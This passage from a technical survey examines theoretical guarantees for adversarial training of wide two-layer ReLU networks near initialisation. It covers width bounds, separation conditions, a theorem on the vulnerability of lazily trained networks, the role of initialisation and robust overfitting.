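Gao and colleagues work out the dependence on ε for one activation function, the quadratic ReLU σ(z) = max(z, 0)², and prove that the robust function exists in this case. Because of a symmetry in this kernel, they also require that no ball overlap a differently labelled ball or that ball's mirror image through the origin. One can always arrange this by appending a constant coordinate to every input.

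The existence proof uses smoothness. Apart from the symmetry condition, a function on the sphere belongs to the kernel's space if all its derivatives up to order (d+3)/2 are bounded, and its norm is at most a constant times that bound. In 10 dimensions this means seven derivatives. By Taylor's theorem, a function that equals −1 throughout one ball and reaches +1 at a distance of 0.5 must have a seventh derivative of at least 2 × 7!/0.5⁷, or about 1.3 million, somewhere in between. In 1,000 dimensions the condition involves 502 derivatives, and the same calculation gives a lower bound with about 1,300 digits.

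A second problem is approximating this function with a finite network. The available result, due to Bach, bounds the *average* squared error over the sphere, with a width inversely proportional to that error. This isn't enough, because an attacker looks for the worst input.

Gao and colleagues convert a bound on the average squared error into a bound on the error at every input. Suppose the network's error exceeds ε at one input and changes by at most c per unit of distance. Then the error is still above ε/2 everywhere within distance ε/(2c). This patch covers a fraction of the sphere of order (ε/c)^(d−1), so it contributes at least about ε² × (ε/c)^(d−1) to the average squared error. To rule out such a patch, the average squared error must be below this amount, which for fixed c is of order ε^(d+1).

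The width in Corollary C.1 is of order (1/ε)^(d+1), up to a logarithm and a constant that depends on the data and the perturbations. With ε = 0.1, that is 10^11 neurons for d = 10 and 10^3,073 for CIFAR-10 images, where d = 3,072. The constant also grows with d, because it contains c to roughly the power d, and the proof's bound on c is exponential in d. The number of training steps grows like the square root of the width, so it is exponential in d too.

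Ji, Telgarsky and Xian (2019) met a similar obstacle for general continuous functions. *Neural tangent kernels, transportation mappings, and universal approximation* shows that networks near initialisation can approximate a continuous function with about (1/s)^(10d) neurons, where s is small and depends on how fast the function can change. Nearly the same proof gives (1/s)^(2d) for shallow ReLU networks with unrestricted weights. With s = 0.1 and d = 10, the counts are 10^100 and 10^20. Both are upper bounds, so the gap doesn't prove that staying near initialisation requires that many more neurons. Both are also exponential in d, as one would expect from a method that has to work for every continuous function.

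Gao and colleagues describe their approximation results as only qualitative guidance, and they believe the required distance R is smaller in reality. They ask whether R might adapt to data with a low-dimensional structure.

### Separation as a gap between inner products

Zhang and colleagues remove the exponential dependence on d by approximating one particular function, a sum of n terms. Each term depends on a single number, the inner product x_i·x, so the input dimension hardly matters.

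Their condition on the data is called *γ-separability*. Every two training inputs must lie at least δ apart, and

γ ≤ δ(δ − 2ρ)

with γ > 0. The product on the right comes from the geometry of unit vectors, for which u·v = 1 − ‖u − v‖²/2. An attacked version of x_i lies within ρ of x_i, so its inner product with x_i is at least b = 1 − ρ²/2. It lies at least δ − ρ from every other training input, so its inner product with any of those is at most a = 1 − (δ − ρ)²/2. The gap b − a works out to exactly δ(δ − 2ρ)/2.

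For random inputs in high dimension, Zhang and colleagues calculate that δ is about √(3/2) ≈ 1.22. They pad each input so that its last coordinate is 1/2, so two random inputs are slightly closer together than perpendicular ones would be. They take ρ to be at most 1/20 in practice. With δ = 1.22 and ρ = 0.05, inner products with the right training input are at least 0.999, inner products with the wrong ones are at most 0.316, and γ can be as large as 1.37.

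The condition also applies to pairs with the same label, although robust classification doesn't require such pairs to be separated. For example, two nearly identical photographs of the same cat violate it.

### A polynomial that imitates a step

The ramp at the start of this section jumps from 0 to 1 inside the gap. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a polynomial q that is close to 1 for z ≥ b and close to 0 for z ≤ a, and define

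f*(x) = Σ_i y_i q(x_i·x)

At an attacked version of x_j, the j-th term is close to y_j and the other n − 1 terms are close to zero. The n errors could all have the same sign, so each must be at most ε/(3n) to keep the total within ε/3. For n = 50,000 and ε = 0.1, each term must be accurate to about 7 × 10^(−7).

To build q, they follow earlier work by Frostig and colleagues and start from the sign function, which is −1 for negative numbers and +1 for positive ones. Since |z| = √(1 − (1 − z²)), one can write sgn(z) = z/|z| and expand the inverse square root as a power series in 1 − z²:

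sgn(z) = z × (1 + (1/2)(1 − z²) + (3/8)(1 − z²)² + …)

At z = 0.5 the first three terms give 0.79 and the first ten give 0.98. Convergence is slower near zero, where the sign function jumps. If the approximation may make this jump anywhere within η of zero, it needs on the order of 1/η² terms, up to a logarithmic factor.

The degree can be reduced to order 1/η by writing each power z^s as an average of Chebyshev polynomials T_k(z), where T_k has degree k. The index k is the end point of a random walk with s steps of ±1. Such a walk rarely ends much farther than √s from its start, so one can drop the high-degree terms with almost no loss of accuracy. This reduces the degree from about 1,000 to about 300 in the example with γ = 1.37, and from about 2 million to about 16,000 for γ = 0.03.

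Shifting and rescaling turns the sign function into a step at the middle of the gap. Zhang and colleagues' Lemma 6.2 states the result as a polynomial of degree at most

D = (24/γ) ln(48n/ε)

whose coefficients are at most of order 2^(6D)/γ. (The formula leaves out a factor 1/γ inside the logarithm that their own lemma on the sign function would supply. For γ = 1.37 this hardly changes D, but for γ = 0.03 it raises D from 13,600 to 16,400.)

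### From the polynomial to a set of weights

Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang proved that, for any polynomial φ and unit vector v, a weighted average over infinitely many random neurons can approximate φ(v·x) as closely as desired, where each neuron counts as 1 if it is on at x and 0 if it is off. A neuron's weight in the average depends only on its bias and on the inner product of v with its weight vector. The largest weight in the average grows with the size of φ's coefficients and exponentially with φ's degree.

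Zhang and colleagues apply this with v = x_i. They split the m neurons into n groups, one per training example, and the i-th group represents y_i q(x_i·x). With 50,000 examples, each group has m/50,000 neurons.

The construction has to turn the desired weights into small movements of the hidden neurons. Every input has last coordinate 1/2, so moving a neuron's weight vector along that coordinate adds a fixed amount to the neuron's contribution when the neuron is on and nothing when it is off. The construction therefore changes only one of the d coordinates of each weight vector. If C is the largest desired weight, each neuron moves by at most about 2nC/m^(2/3), which puts the network inside the ball allowed by the regret bound with R of order nC.

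The proof must also show that a finite sample of neurons is accurate at every input, since the attacker chooses the input. Allen-Zhu and colleagues bounded only the average error over a data distribution. Here the construction uses fixed weights for each random neuron, so the network's output at any single input is a sum of independent bounded terms, and a large error is exponentially unlikely. A fine net of inputs extends this bound to the rest of the sphere.

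The total error at an attacked training input then has three parts:

- ε/3, because the polynomial only approximates a step.
- ε/3, because the network has finitely many neurons.
- Order R²/m^(1/6), because the real network differs from its linearisation.

A wide enough network makes the last part smaller than ε/3 as well. This is Theorem 5.3. If the training set is γ-separable, then with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(m^(1/3))) there is a network within R/m^(2/3) per neuron of initialisation that has a robust training loss of at most ε, provided that

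m ≥ poly(d, (n/ε)^(1/γ)) and R = poly((n/ε)^(1/γ)).

Theorem 4.1 combines the existence of a robust network near initialisation with the regret bound. It shows that adversarial training reaches a surrogate loss of at most ε with the same step size and number of steps as in that bound. The theorem assumes nothing about the kernel's function space and has no exponential dependence on d. Its only assumption beyond those of the regret bound is the separation condition on the data.

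### What "polynomial width" means here

If γ is a fixed number, the width is a polynomial in d, n and 1/ε. But 1/γ appears in the exponent, and the constant in front of it is large. Substituting D into the coefficient bound gives

2^(6D) ≈ (48n/ε)^(100/γ)

For random inputs with γ = 1.37, the exponent is 73. Doubling the number of training examples multiplies the coefficient bound by about 10^22.

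The table below uses n = 50,000 and ε = 0.1, with all constants set to 1. It uses the coefficient bound as stated, sets R to n times that bound, and applies the width condition m ≥ (R²/ε)^24 from the regret argument without projection. The true complexity of the polynomial includes further factors that grow with the degree, so the proof would require larger widths than those shown.

| δ | ρ | γ | Degree bound D | Coefficient bound | Resulting width |
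|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 0.05 | 1.37 | 299 | 10^539 | 10^26,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1,360 | 10^2,455 | 10^118,000 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 4,530 | 10^8,185 | 10^393,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 6,800 | 10^12,300 | 10^590,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 13,600 | 10^24,600 | 10^1,180,000 |

Even in the most favourable row, the number of neurons has 26,000 digits, and the number of training steps, R²/ε², has about 1,090 digits. The ramp network achieves the same robust fit with 100,000 neurons. Most of the difference comes from keeping the weights near initialisation and from how the proof does this, since robust fitting alone needs relatively few neurons when the training inputs are this far apart.

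Relaxing the target error ε barely helps, because the degree depends on ε only logarithmically. An error just under 1 is enough to get the correct sign at every attacked input, but even setting ε = 1 lowers the degree bound in the first row only from 299 to 258.

Comparing Gao and colleagues' formula with the table is misleading if its unspecified constant is left out, because that constant may grow faster than exponentially with d. Without it, the formula gives 10^3,073 for CIFAR-10, much smaller than any number in the table. The advantage of Zhang and colleagues' theorem is that, with γ, n and ε fixed, doubling the input dimension multiplies the required width by at most about 8, up to logarithmic factors.

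### What happens as the perturbations shrink

With ρ = 0 there is no attack and adversarial training becomes ordinary training, but the width requirement does not reduce to the one for ordinary training. In the table's rows with δ = 0.3, reducing ρ from 0.1 to 0 divides the degree bound by only three, and the width is still exponential in 1/γ, where γ is now δ². Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

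For comparison, *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) proves that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network succeeds at a width of order n³ log³(n/p), where p is the allowed failure probability. The bound also contains factors that depend on the angles between training inputs and on the spectrum of the data matrix. With n = 50,000, p = 0.01 and those factors set to 1, the width is about 5 × 10^17.

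Part of the excess comes from the choice of polynomial. Eremenko and Yuditskii proved that a polynomial imitating the sign function needs a degree of order 1/η, up to logarithms, so the construction is nearly optimal for a jump in the middle of the interval from −1 to 1. But the jump here is close to the end point z = 1, where polynomials can change much faster. For δ = 0.3 and ρ = 0, the polynomial has to equal 1 at z = 1 and stay below 7 × 10^(−7) for all z up to 0.955. A rescaled Chebyshev polynomial of degree 50 does this, whereas the table gives a degree of 4,530.

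However, no polynomial of lower degree works, because Chebyshev polynomials are optimal for this task. The minimum degree grows like 1/δ as the training inputs get closer together. A better polynomial would make the numbers far less extreme, but a width exponential in the degree would still be exponential in 1/δ.

The proof for ordinary training avoids the problem by letting the terms of f* overlap and choosing their n coefficients jointly. It solves a linear system in the kernel matrix so that the overlaps cancel at the n training points. In adversarial training, the same n coefficients would have to make the overlaps cancel throughout the ball around each training point. Zhang and colleagues instead fix each coefficient at y_i and make the overlaps tiny everywhere. They suggest that proving a width polynomial in 1/γ is enough may require a better understanding of which functions overparameterized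 networks can express.

### How far apart real images are

The table's first row assumes random inputs, but photographs aren't random. Zhang and colleagues sampled 500 images from the CIFAR-10 training set and measured the distance from each to its nearest neighbour in the whole set. They concluded that all but "probably a very small fraction" of the images have no very close neighbours.

The theorem depends on the smallest distance in the entire training set, which a sample of 500 may miss. If 100 of the 50,000 images had a near-duplicate, a random sample of 500 would contain one of them on average and miss all of them 37% of the time.

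Zhang and colleagues propose leaving the few close images out of the training set and counting them as errors. Dropping 100 images would raise the robust training error by at most 0.2 percentage points. Raising the cutoff for δ drops more images but lowers the width bound. At ρ = 0.05, raising δ from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the degree bound from 6,800 to 1,360.

When near-duplicates have the same label, two terms of f* switch on at once and the output is close to 2 instead of 1, a difficulty specific to this construction. Near-duplicates with different labels are an obstacle for any construction, because if δ < 2ρ their perturbation balls can overlap, and then no classifier can label both balls correctly.

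The measurement supports the assumption that δ is well above 2ρ for most images, but it doesn't support a large γ. A typical nearest-neighbour distance of 0.6 would comfortably satisfy the assumption, yet the required width would still be a number with 118,000 digits.

### Later work on the bound

Zhang and colleagues named two improvements as next steps, a width polynomial in 1/γ and an extension to deeper networks. Neither seems to have appeared by October 2026, nor does any other theorem with a better dependence on width, depth or separation for adversarial training near initialisation.

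For deep networks, then, only half of the guarantee is explicit. Gao and colleagues' deep-network theorem compares training with the best network in the ball, but to show that a good one exists, they rely on the fact that a deep network contains a two-layer network. A second reviewer of their paper suggested that the width required of a deep network could instead depend on the size of the smallest network, at a given depth, that represents the target function. Extra depth would then help whenever it makes the target easier to represent.

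## Why lazily trained networks can remain vulnerable

The existence proofs place a robust network inside a ball around initialisation, and the regret bound shows that adversarial training does about as well as that network. Wang and colleagues proved a theorem that seems to contradict these results. With standard random initialisation, every two-layer ReLU network in the lazy regime changes its prediction on almost every input after one small gradient step on that input. The theorem covers all weights in the ball at once, so it applies to ordinary training, adversarial training and any other method that keeps the weights there.

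### One step against every lazy network

This section uses the network and lazy regime defined in the first section, so each neuron can move by at most C_0/√m, where the constant C_0 does not depend on the width m or the input dimension d.

Fix an input x before drawing the weights. Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − p over the draw, every network in the lazy regime satisfies

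sign f(x + v; W) ≠ sign f(x; W), with v = η ∇_x f(x; W) and |η| = C_2/‖∇_x f(x; W)‖²

The step v follows the gradient of the output in the input, in whichever direction moves the output toward zero. Its length is of order 1/√d. The width has to satisfy

max(d^2.4, C_3 ln(1/p)) ≤ m ≤ C_4 exp(d^0.24)

A corollary extends this to a whole data distribution. With p = 0.01, at most 1% of the data escapes the attack on average over initialisations, so more than 10% of the data can escape for at most 10% of initialisations. For the other initialisations, every lazy network has a robust error of at least 0.9. Each point x that doesn't escape counts towards this error, because either the network already misclassifies x, or it classifies x correctly and x + v is an adversarial example.

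The corollary holds for any distribution on the unit sphere that doesn't depend on the initial weights. This includes the uniform distribution over the training set, so the robust training error is also at least 0.9. With the loss |f − y| and labels ±1, a prediction with the wrong sign has a loss of at least 1, so every comparison network in the ball has a robust training loss of at least 0.9. The regret bound would still be true, but it would guarantee almost nothing, because a network that outputs zero everywhere already has a loss of 1.

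### Random networks are nearly linear

The proof builds on work about untrained networks. The basic idea already appears in a random linear function, f(x) = w·x, where w has d standard Gaussian entries and x has length 1. The output is a standard Gaussian, typically about 1 in size, while the gradient is w itself, with length about √d. A step of length |f|/‖w‖, or about 1/√d, is enough to bring the output to zero. For d = 784, the number of pixels in a small handwritten-digit image, the step length is about 0.036.

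Daniely and Shacham showed in 2020, using an attack with many gradient steps, that the same thing happens in random ReLU networks if each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed most of the width restriction for two-layer networks and showed that one step is enough. Their ReLU result requires a width m of at least order d log² d, so the original conjecture was still open in a small gap around m ≈ d.

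Bubeck and colleagues prove that a random two-layer network is almost linear in its input over distances much shorter than the input itself, though the function may be very complicated over distances comparable to the input. An attacker needs to move only about 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the input dimension, and the gradient hardly changes over that distance. Bubeck and colleagues see this as support for a 2015 hypothesis by Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear.

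For ReLU networks they also point out an adversarial direction that works for every input, the vector u = (1/√m) Σ_s a_s w_s. It sums the signed weight vectors of all the neurons, whereas the gradient at x includes only the neurons that are on at x. The gradient has length about √(d/2), and moving along u changes the output at a rate of about √d/2. A universal perturbation therefore needs to be only about 40% longer than one computed for a particular input to have the same effect.

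*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers. The perturbation that flips the output's sign still has a relative length of order 1/√d, but the constant grows exponentially with depth. At each layer, the narrowest layer up to that point controls how sensitive the signal is, because a ball of inputs can't occupy more dimensions after passing through a layer than that layer has neurons.

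The result for deep networks is proved only for extremely wide ones. The proof requires the narrowest layer to have at least (Cℓ ln d_max)^(240ℓ) neurons, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers and d_max is the largest width. With two hidden layers of equal width and C = 1, each layer needs about 10^1,900 neurons.

Some limit on depth is also necessary. Bartlett and colleagues show that a random ReLU network whose depth grows polynomially with d can compute an almost constant function. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but only because it gives nearly every input the same label. They left open whether trained networks keep the near-linear behaviour of random ones, and the theorem about lazy training resolves this question for two-layer networks.

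### The three bounds after training

Wang and colleagues' argument requires that, for every set of weights in the ball, the output is small, the gradient is large, and the gradient stays nearly constant along the step.

At initialisation the output at x is a sum of m random terms divided by √m, with typical size 0.7. Training changes each neuron's value at x by at most C_0/√m, and after the factor 1/√m the m changes add up to at most C_0. With probability at least 1 − p, then,

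|f(x; W)| ≤ 2√(ln(2/p)) + C_0

This is why the theorem limits the neurons' movements to order 1/√m. If the neurons could move farther, training could increase the output without limit as the width grew.

The network's gradient with respect to the input x is (1/√m) Σ_s a_s w_s, summed over the neurons that are on at x. At initialisation, the part of each weight vector perpendicular to x is independent of whether the neuron is on, so the sum is a Gaussian vector of length about √(d/2). During training, the movement of the weight vectors shifts the gradient by at most C_0, which doesn't grow with d. It can also switch neurons on or off, but only about C_0√m of them at most. These neurons are a fraction of at most order 1/√m of the network, so switching them changes the gradient by at most order √d/m^(1/4). For large d and m, the gradient therefore still has length at least √d/4 after training.

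The third bound concerns neurons that switch as the input moves from x to x + v. For d = 1 million and a perturbation of length 5/√d = 0.005, at most about 2.6% of the initial neurons switch. The gradient therefore changes by much less than its own length, at least for one fixed perturbation. The proof must cover every perturbation of that length and every direction in which the gradient could change, so it uses a net, as the uniform linearisation did.

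Together, these bounds limit how far an attack has to move the input. A step of length s against the gradient lowers the output by at least s times the gradient's length, minus s times the largest change in the gradient along the step. With C_0 = 10 and p = 0.01, the output is at most 14.6. Dividing this by √d/4, the lower bound on the gradient's length, gives a distance of about 58/√d, and allowing for changes in the gradient would increase it. For d = 784, the distance is 2.1, which is longer than the diameter of the unit sphere, so the stated constants give no useful information for digit images. For d = 3 million, it is 0.034.

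### No admissible width at ordinary dimensions

The width condition has the same problem. With C_3 and C_4 set to 1 and d = 784, the network must have at least 784^2.4 ≈ 8.8 million neurons and at most exp(784^0.24) ≈ 141, so no width satisfies both limits. The limits cross only near d = 3 million, the number of values in a colour photograph of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, where the admissible width is about 3 × 10^15.

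The exponents in the limits on m come from the net that covers all perturbations and directions. For a single perturbation, the gradient-change bound is d^(−1/8) up to logarithms, and extending it to the whole net multiplies it by about √(d ln(md)). The product stays below √d only if ln(md) is well below d^(1/4), which gives the upper limit exp(d^0.24). The lower limit comes from the jumps in the ReLU gradient between net points. The proof requires that no more than about √m neurons switch near each point, which holds reliably across the whole net only if √m exceeds roughly d ln(md).

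The upper limit depends partly on the exponent 0.24, which Bubeck and colleagues kept for clarity. They remark that for random networks, a small change to their proof would allow any exponent below 1/2. If the same change worked for lazily trained networks, any exponent above 0.42 would raise the upper limit above the lower one at d = 784. The unspecified constants could also change both limits substantially.

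Bubeck and colleagues left open the case of widths exponential in d, which they expected to resemble the infinite-width limit, where a random network becomes a Gaussian process. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) studies random two-layer networks whose width m(d) grows with the dimension d. It proves that a gradient-based perturbation flips the sign of the network's output with high probability, while the perturbation's length relative to the input goes to zero. This suggests that the exponential cap on width comes from the proof technique, at least for untrained networks.

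### Zeros against ones

The theorem covers no realistic network, at least with constants of 1, so the experiments matter more. Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks to distinguish handwritten 0s and 1s from the standard MNIST dataset, using 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images. They resized the images so that d ranged from 25 to 784.

In the first experiment, networks of width 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 were trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without attacks. Training stopped if any neuron moved more than C_0/√m, with C_0 between 10 and 40. Every network had a test error below 1%. The experiment then measured the shortest step along the gradient that changed the prediction for each test image. As predicted, the gradient's length grew roughly like √d, and the length of this step relative to the input shrank like 1/√d. A larger C_0 made the networks somewhat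 harder to fool.

The second experiment is closer to the convergence theorems. It used adversarial training with a 100-step PGD attack on unit-length images and projected the weights back into the allowed ball during training. At width 1,000 and C_0 = 10, the networks withstood perturbations of radius ρ up to about 5/√d, but slightly larger ones reduced robust test accuracy to zero. This threshold is about 0.18 for the full-size images.

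Another experiment fixed d = 784 and ρ = 0.2 and varied the width m and how far the weights could move. Robust accuracy was zero when the movement was well below 25/√m per neuron. Just beyond that limit, training produced networks that the PGD attack never fooled. The digits are therefore far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist at ρ = 0.2, and the failure comes from restricting the weights.

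The curves 5/√d and 25/√m are only rough fits. For d = 784 and m = 1,000, the first curve implies that C_0 = 10 is enough to make the network robust to perturbations just below 0.18, while the second implies that robustness to perturbations of 0.2 requires C_0 = 25. That would be a large increase in movement for a small increase in ρ.

The narrowest networks here are barely lazy. At width 1,000, C_0 = 10 allows each neuron's weight vector to move by 0.32, about 1% of its initial length. But a neuron's value at a unit input is typically about 1, so about a quarter of the neurons could switch between on and off. At C_0 = 25, more than half could switch. At width 100,000, even C_0 = 25 allows only about 6% to switch.

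Wang and colleagues argue that an easy dataset makes a stronger case, because the bound applies to the worst dataset and one would expect it to be loose on zeros and ones. This is a fair argument about the scaling with d. But the experiments don't test other architectures or initialisations, and initialisation is crucial for the comparison with the convergence theorems.

### Does this refute the convergence theorems?

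Gao and colleagues assume (Assumption 5.2) that the kernel's function space contains a robust classifier. Wang and colleagues write that their result may suggest this assumption is wrong, if one ignores differences they call "potentially unimportant", such as the earlier paper's use of a smooth activation and of output weights tied together in pairs. They add that the earlier theorem bounds the excess over the best robust loss in the ball, and that it concerns training data while theirs concerns test data.

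The pairing removes the conflict. The corollary also applies to the training set, so distinguishing training from test data would not be enough. Neither paper works out the pairing's effect on the input gradient, but it follows from the definitions.

With paired initialisation, the initial output is zero at every input, so its gradient with respect to the input is also zero everywhere. The second of the three bounds, a gradient of length at least √d/4, therefore fails at initialisation, and the rest of the argument no longer applies.

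Suppose the training set has two inputs, c and −c, with labels +1 and −1. The linear function c·x classifies both correctly and has a gradient of length 1. Representing it requires each neuron to move only 2/√m, along c or against it depending on the neuron's sign, which corresponds to C_0 = 2 in any dimension. With paired initialisation and a large width, the resulting network is close to c·x, and an attacker would have to move a training input by about 1 to change its prediction.

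If the weights make the same movements from a standard initialisation, the network computes c·x plus the random function it started with. For d = 784, the random function adds a gradient of length 19.8, about 20 times that of the useful signal. The output at c is 1 plus or minus about 0.7, so a perturbation of roughly 0.05 is typically enough to flip its sign. Both networks contain the same useful part, c·x, so the second network's vulnerability comes entirely from its initial random function.

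Zhang and colleagues' initialisation makes the random function small without using pairs. The initial output is of order m^(−1/3), and the initial input gradient is about √(d/2)/m^(1/3), or about 0.0002 at d = 784 and m = 10^15.

One can also put their network on the standard scale by multiplying all hidden weights and biases by √m, which raises their variance from 1/m to 1. This only multiplies the ReLU network's output by a positive number, so the output's sign doesn't change. The movement they allow grows from R/m^(2/3) to R/m^(1/6), which equals R·m^(1/3)/√m. In the lazy-regime theorem, this corresponds to C_0 = R·m^(1/3), which grows with the width, but the theorem requires C_0 to be constant.

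| | Wang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues, two layers | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical initial output | 0.7 | 0 | m^(−1/3) |
| Initial input gradient | √(d/2) | 0 | √(d/2)/m^(1/3) |
| C_0 on the standard scale | fixed constant | R, set by the data and ε | R·m^(1/3) |
| Robust network in the ball | none | yes, under Assumption 5.2 | yes, for γ-separable data |

The middle column treats the total movement R as if the neurons shared it equally, which makes R/√m each.

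The size of the ball also matters when the initialisation is standard. If about half the neurons are active at x, moving each by C_0/√m can raise the output at x by at most C_0/2. If the gradient has length √(d/2), the prediction can withstand a perturbation of length ρ only if the output is at least ρ√(d/2), so C_0 must be at least about ρ√(2d). For d = 784 and ρ = 0.2 this gives 8. The value found in the experiments was 25. A larger value is plausible because the estimate assumes that every neuron moves in the ideal direction for a single input. Training could instead cancel the random gradient, but the weight movement itself changes that gradient by at most about C_0/2, so this also requires C_0 of order √d.

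A fixed C_0 therefore fails once the dimension d is large enough, while a C_0 that grows like √d may succeed. In the theorem by Gao and colleagues, R can depend on the dataset, the perturbations and ε, but not on the width. The theorem allows R to grow with d, although they believe that the R needed in practice is smaller than their proof requires.

The lazy-regime theorem doesn't refute Assumption 5.2, because the assumption concerns functions in the kernel's space, which doesn't include a finite network's random initial function. Gao and colleagues also prove the assumption for one activation, the quadratic ReLU, when the perturbation balls don't overlap. But the theorem does show that the existence result can fail if one keeps the same R and switches to a standard initialisation.

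This affects their theorem for deep networks more directly, because that theorem uses independent Gaussian weights without pairing. The initial output is therefore not zero, and the random initial function probably has a gradient of order √d in the input. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to more layers. If it does, the best robust loss in a ball of fixed radius R would be high for deep networks too, and the deep-network theorem would compare adversarial training with a network that isn't robust.

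Repeating the digit experiments with paired neurons, at the same width and C_0, could test this explanation. If the random initial gradient is the main cause, the collapse near 5/√d should move to much larger perturbations. The published experiments used only the standard initialisation.

### Width, depth and the scale of the initial weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied how the same choices affect robustness in deeper networks, with a different measure. They define *perturbation stability* as the average of

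|∇_x f(x; W)·(x − x̂)|

over inputs x and over points x̂ drawn at random from the ball of radius ρ around x. For lazy training they also average over the initial weights. A larger value means worse robustness.

This measures the effect of random noise, which is much milder than an attack. For the two-layer network at d = 784, an attacker who moves an input by ρ along the gradient changes the output by about 19.8ρ. A random perturbation from the ball of radius ρ changes it by about 0.56ρ on average, which is about 35 times less. A network can therefore appear stable by this measure and still have adversarial examples very close to every input.

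Their main bound for lazy training depends on the width m, the depth L and the variances of the initial weights. Under the scaling common in NTK theory, and with a single output, stability divided by ρ is at most a constant times

√(L³m)·e^(−m/L³) + 1

As the width m grows, the first term of the bound rises until m = L³/2, where L is the depth, and then falls exponentially. For a network of depth 10, it peaks at about 430 at a width of 500 and falls to 0.14 by width 10,000. The bound then levels off at a constant. Earlier bounds by other groups grew like √m, which suggested that networks become steadily less robust as they get wider.

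The levelling-off is consistent with the result about single gradient steps. At any large width, the gradient of the two-layer network has length about √(d/2), so random noise has a constant effect on the output, while an attack has an effect larger by a factor of order √d. Extra width therefore neither causes nor removes the vulnerability.

The effect of depth depends on the initialisation. With NTK scaling or He initialisation, which is common for ReLU networks, the bound grows polynomially with depth. With LeCun initialisation, whose weight variance is half as large, each additional layer multiplies the bound by √2/2, so going from 2 layers to 10 divides it by 16.

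This benefit needs careful interpretation because perturbation stability does not account for output size. Halving a network's output at every input halves the measure, but every adversarial example still works. Bartlett and colleagues note that the scale of the random weights does not affect the relative perturbation needed to flip a ReLU network's sign. Before training, then, a deep LeCun network is no more robust to a sign-flipping attack merely because its output is smaller. Training could make the smaller scale an advantage, because the outputs must grow to the size of the labels while the random initial gradient stays small, as with the small-output initialisation above. However, Zhu and colleagues note that deep networks initialised this way are hard to train because the signal loses half its energy in every layer.

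Experiments on MNIST tested the bounds using fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384, trained without attacks. At all five depths, perturbation stability first rose with width and then fell. It increased with depth under He initialisation and decreased under LeCun initialisation, as the bounds predict.

Outside the lazy regime, the theory covers two-layer networks early in training. If the initial weights are very small, with a standard deviation of 1/m^c with c at least 1.5, and the width m is much larger than n², the bound on perturbation stability falls steadily as the width grows, without the initial rise. In the experiments, two-layer networks initialized with a standard deviation of 1/m² had much lower perturbation stability than lazily trained ones, and wider networks did better.

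Part of this difference may also come from scale. A network with such small initial weights starts with an output close to zero, and its output and gradient remain small early in training. It therefore counts as robust on this measure even if a small perturbation would flip the sign of its output. Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which robustness returned beyond 25/√m, is better evidence that larger weight movements help, because it used adversarial training and measured accuracy under attack.

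## Robust test error of networks trained near initialisation

The convergence theorems concern the training inputs. On new inputs, robust error often starts to rise partway through training.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 against a PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The network's error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the robust training loss kept falling. They call this *robust overfitting*.

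On every dataset tested, robust test error reached its lowest point before training ended and then rose. By the end of training it had risen by 6.6 percentage points on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet, where the perturbation radius was 4/255. In ordinary training, by contrast, test error usually keeps falling even after the network fits every training label.

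Rice and colleagues found that early stopping was the best remedy. With it, plain PGD training matched the 43.4% robust test error reported for TRADES, a newer method that had looked like a substantial improvement. TRADES also overfitted, and its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6% in their reproduction. The best checkpoints were chosen by test error, so the best figures are somewhat optimistic. Weight penalties and data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Extra unlabelled data did better at some epochs, but the test error fluctuated widely.

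Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, cite several later methods that reduce robust overfitting in practice. Robust overfitting still has no agreed explanation, and the theoretical accounts below give different mechanisms. In April 2026, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* still described early stopping as necessary for wide networks.

### Reaching the best possible robust test loss

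Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, prove that lazy adversarial training can come arbitrarily close to the lowest robust test loss that any function achieves. They compare against this loss rather than zero because it may be high, for example if the two classes overlap once an attacker can move the inputs.

The network has two layers, ReLU activations, standard Gaussian initial weights and an output factor κ/√m, where the designer chooses the constant κ. The loss is logistic, ln(1 + e^(−y·f)). The inputs lie in the unit ball and may follow any distribution, and the labels may be noisy. The attacker may use any closed set of perturbations that varies regularly with the input, such as the usual balls, and ρ is the length of the longest perturbation. The theorem doesn't require the training inputs to be separated.

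Training takes gradient steps of size η on the robust training loss. It stops after T steps, or earlier if the weights move farther than 2R from initialisation, and then keeps the iterate Ŵ with the lowest robust training loss. With high probability, for every comparison network W* within distance R of initialisation,

L_test(Ŵ) ≤ 2/(2 − ηκ²) × L_test,lin(W*) + E

Here L_test is the robust loss on fresh examples, and L_test,lin is the same loss for the linearised network. For small ηκ², the error E is, up to constants and logarithms,

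R²/(ηT) + κR(d + √(ρm))/√n + κR^(4/3) d^(1/3)/m^(1/6)

The first term shrinks with more training steps, as in the regret bound. The second comes from having only n examples, and the third is the linearisation error.

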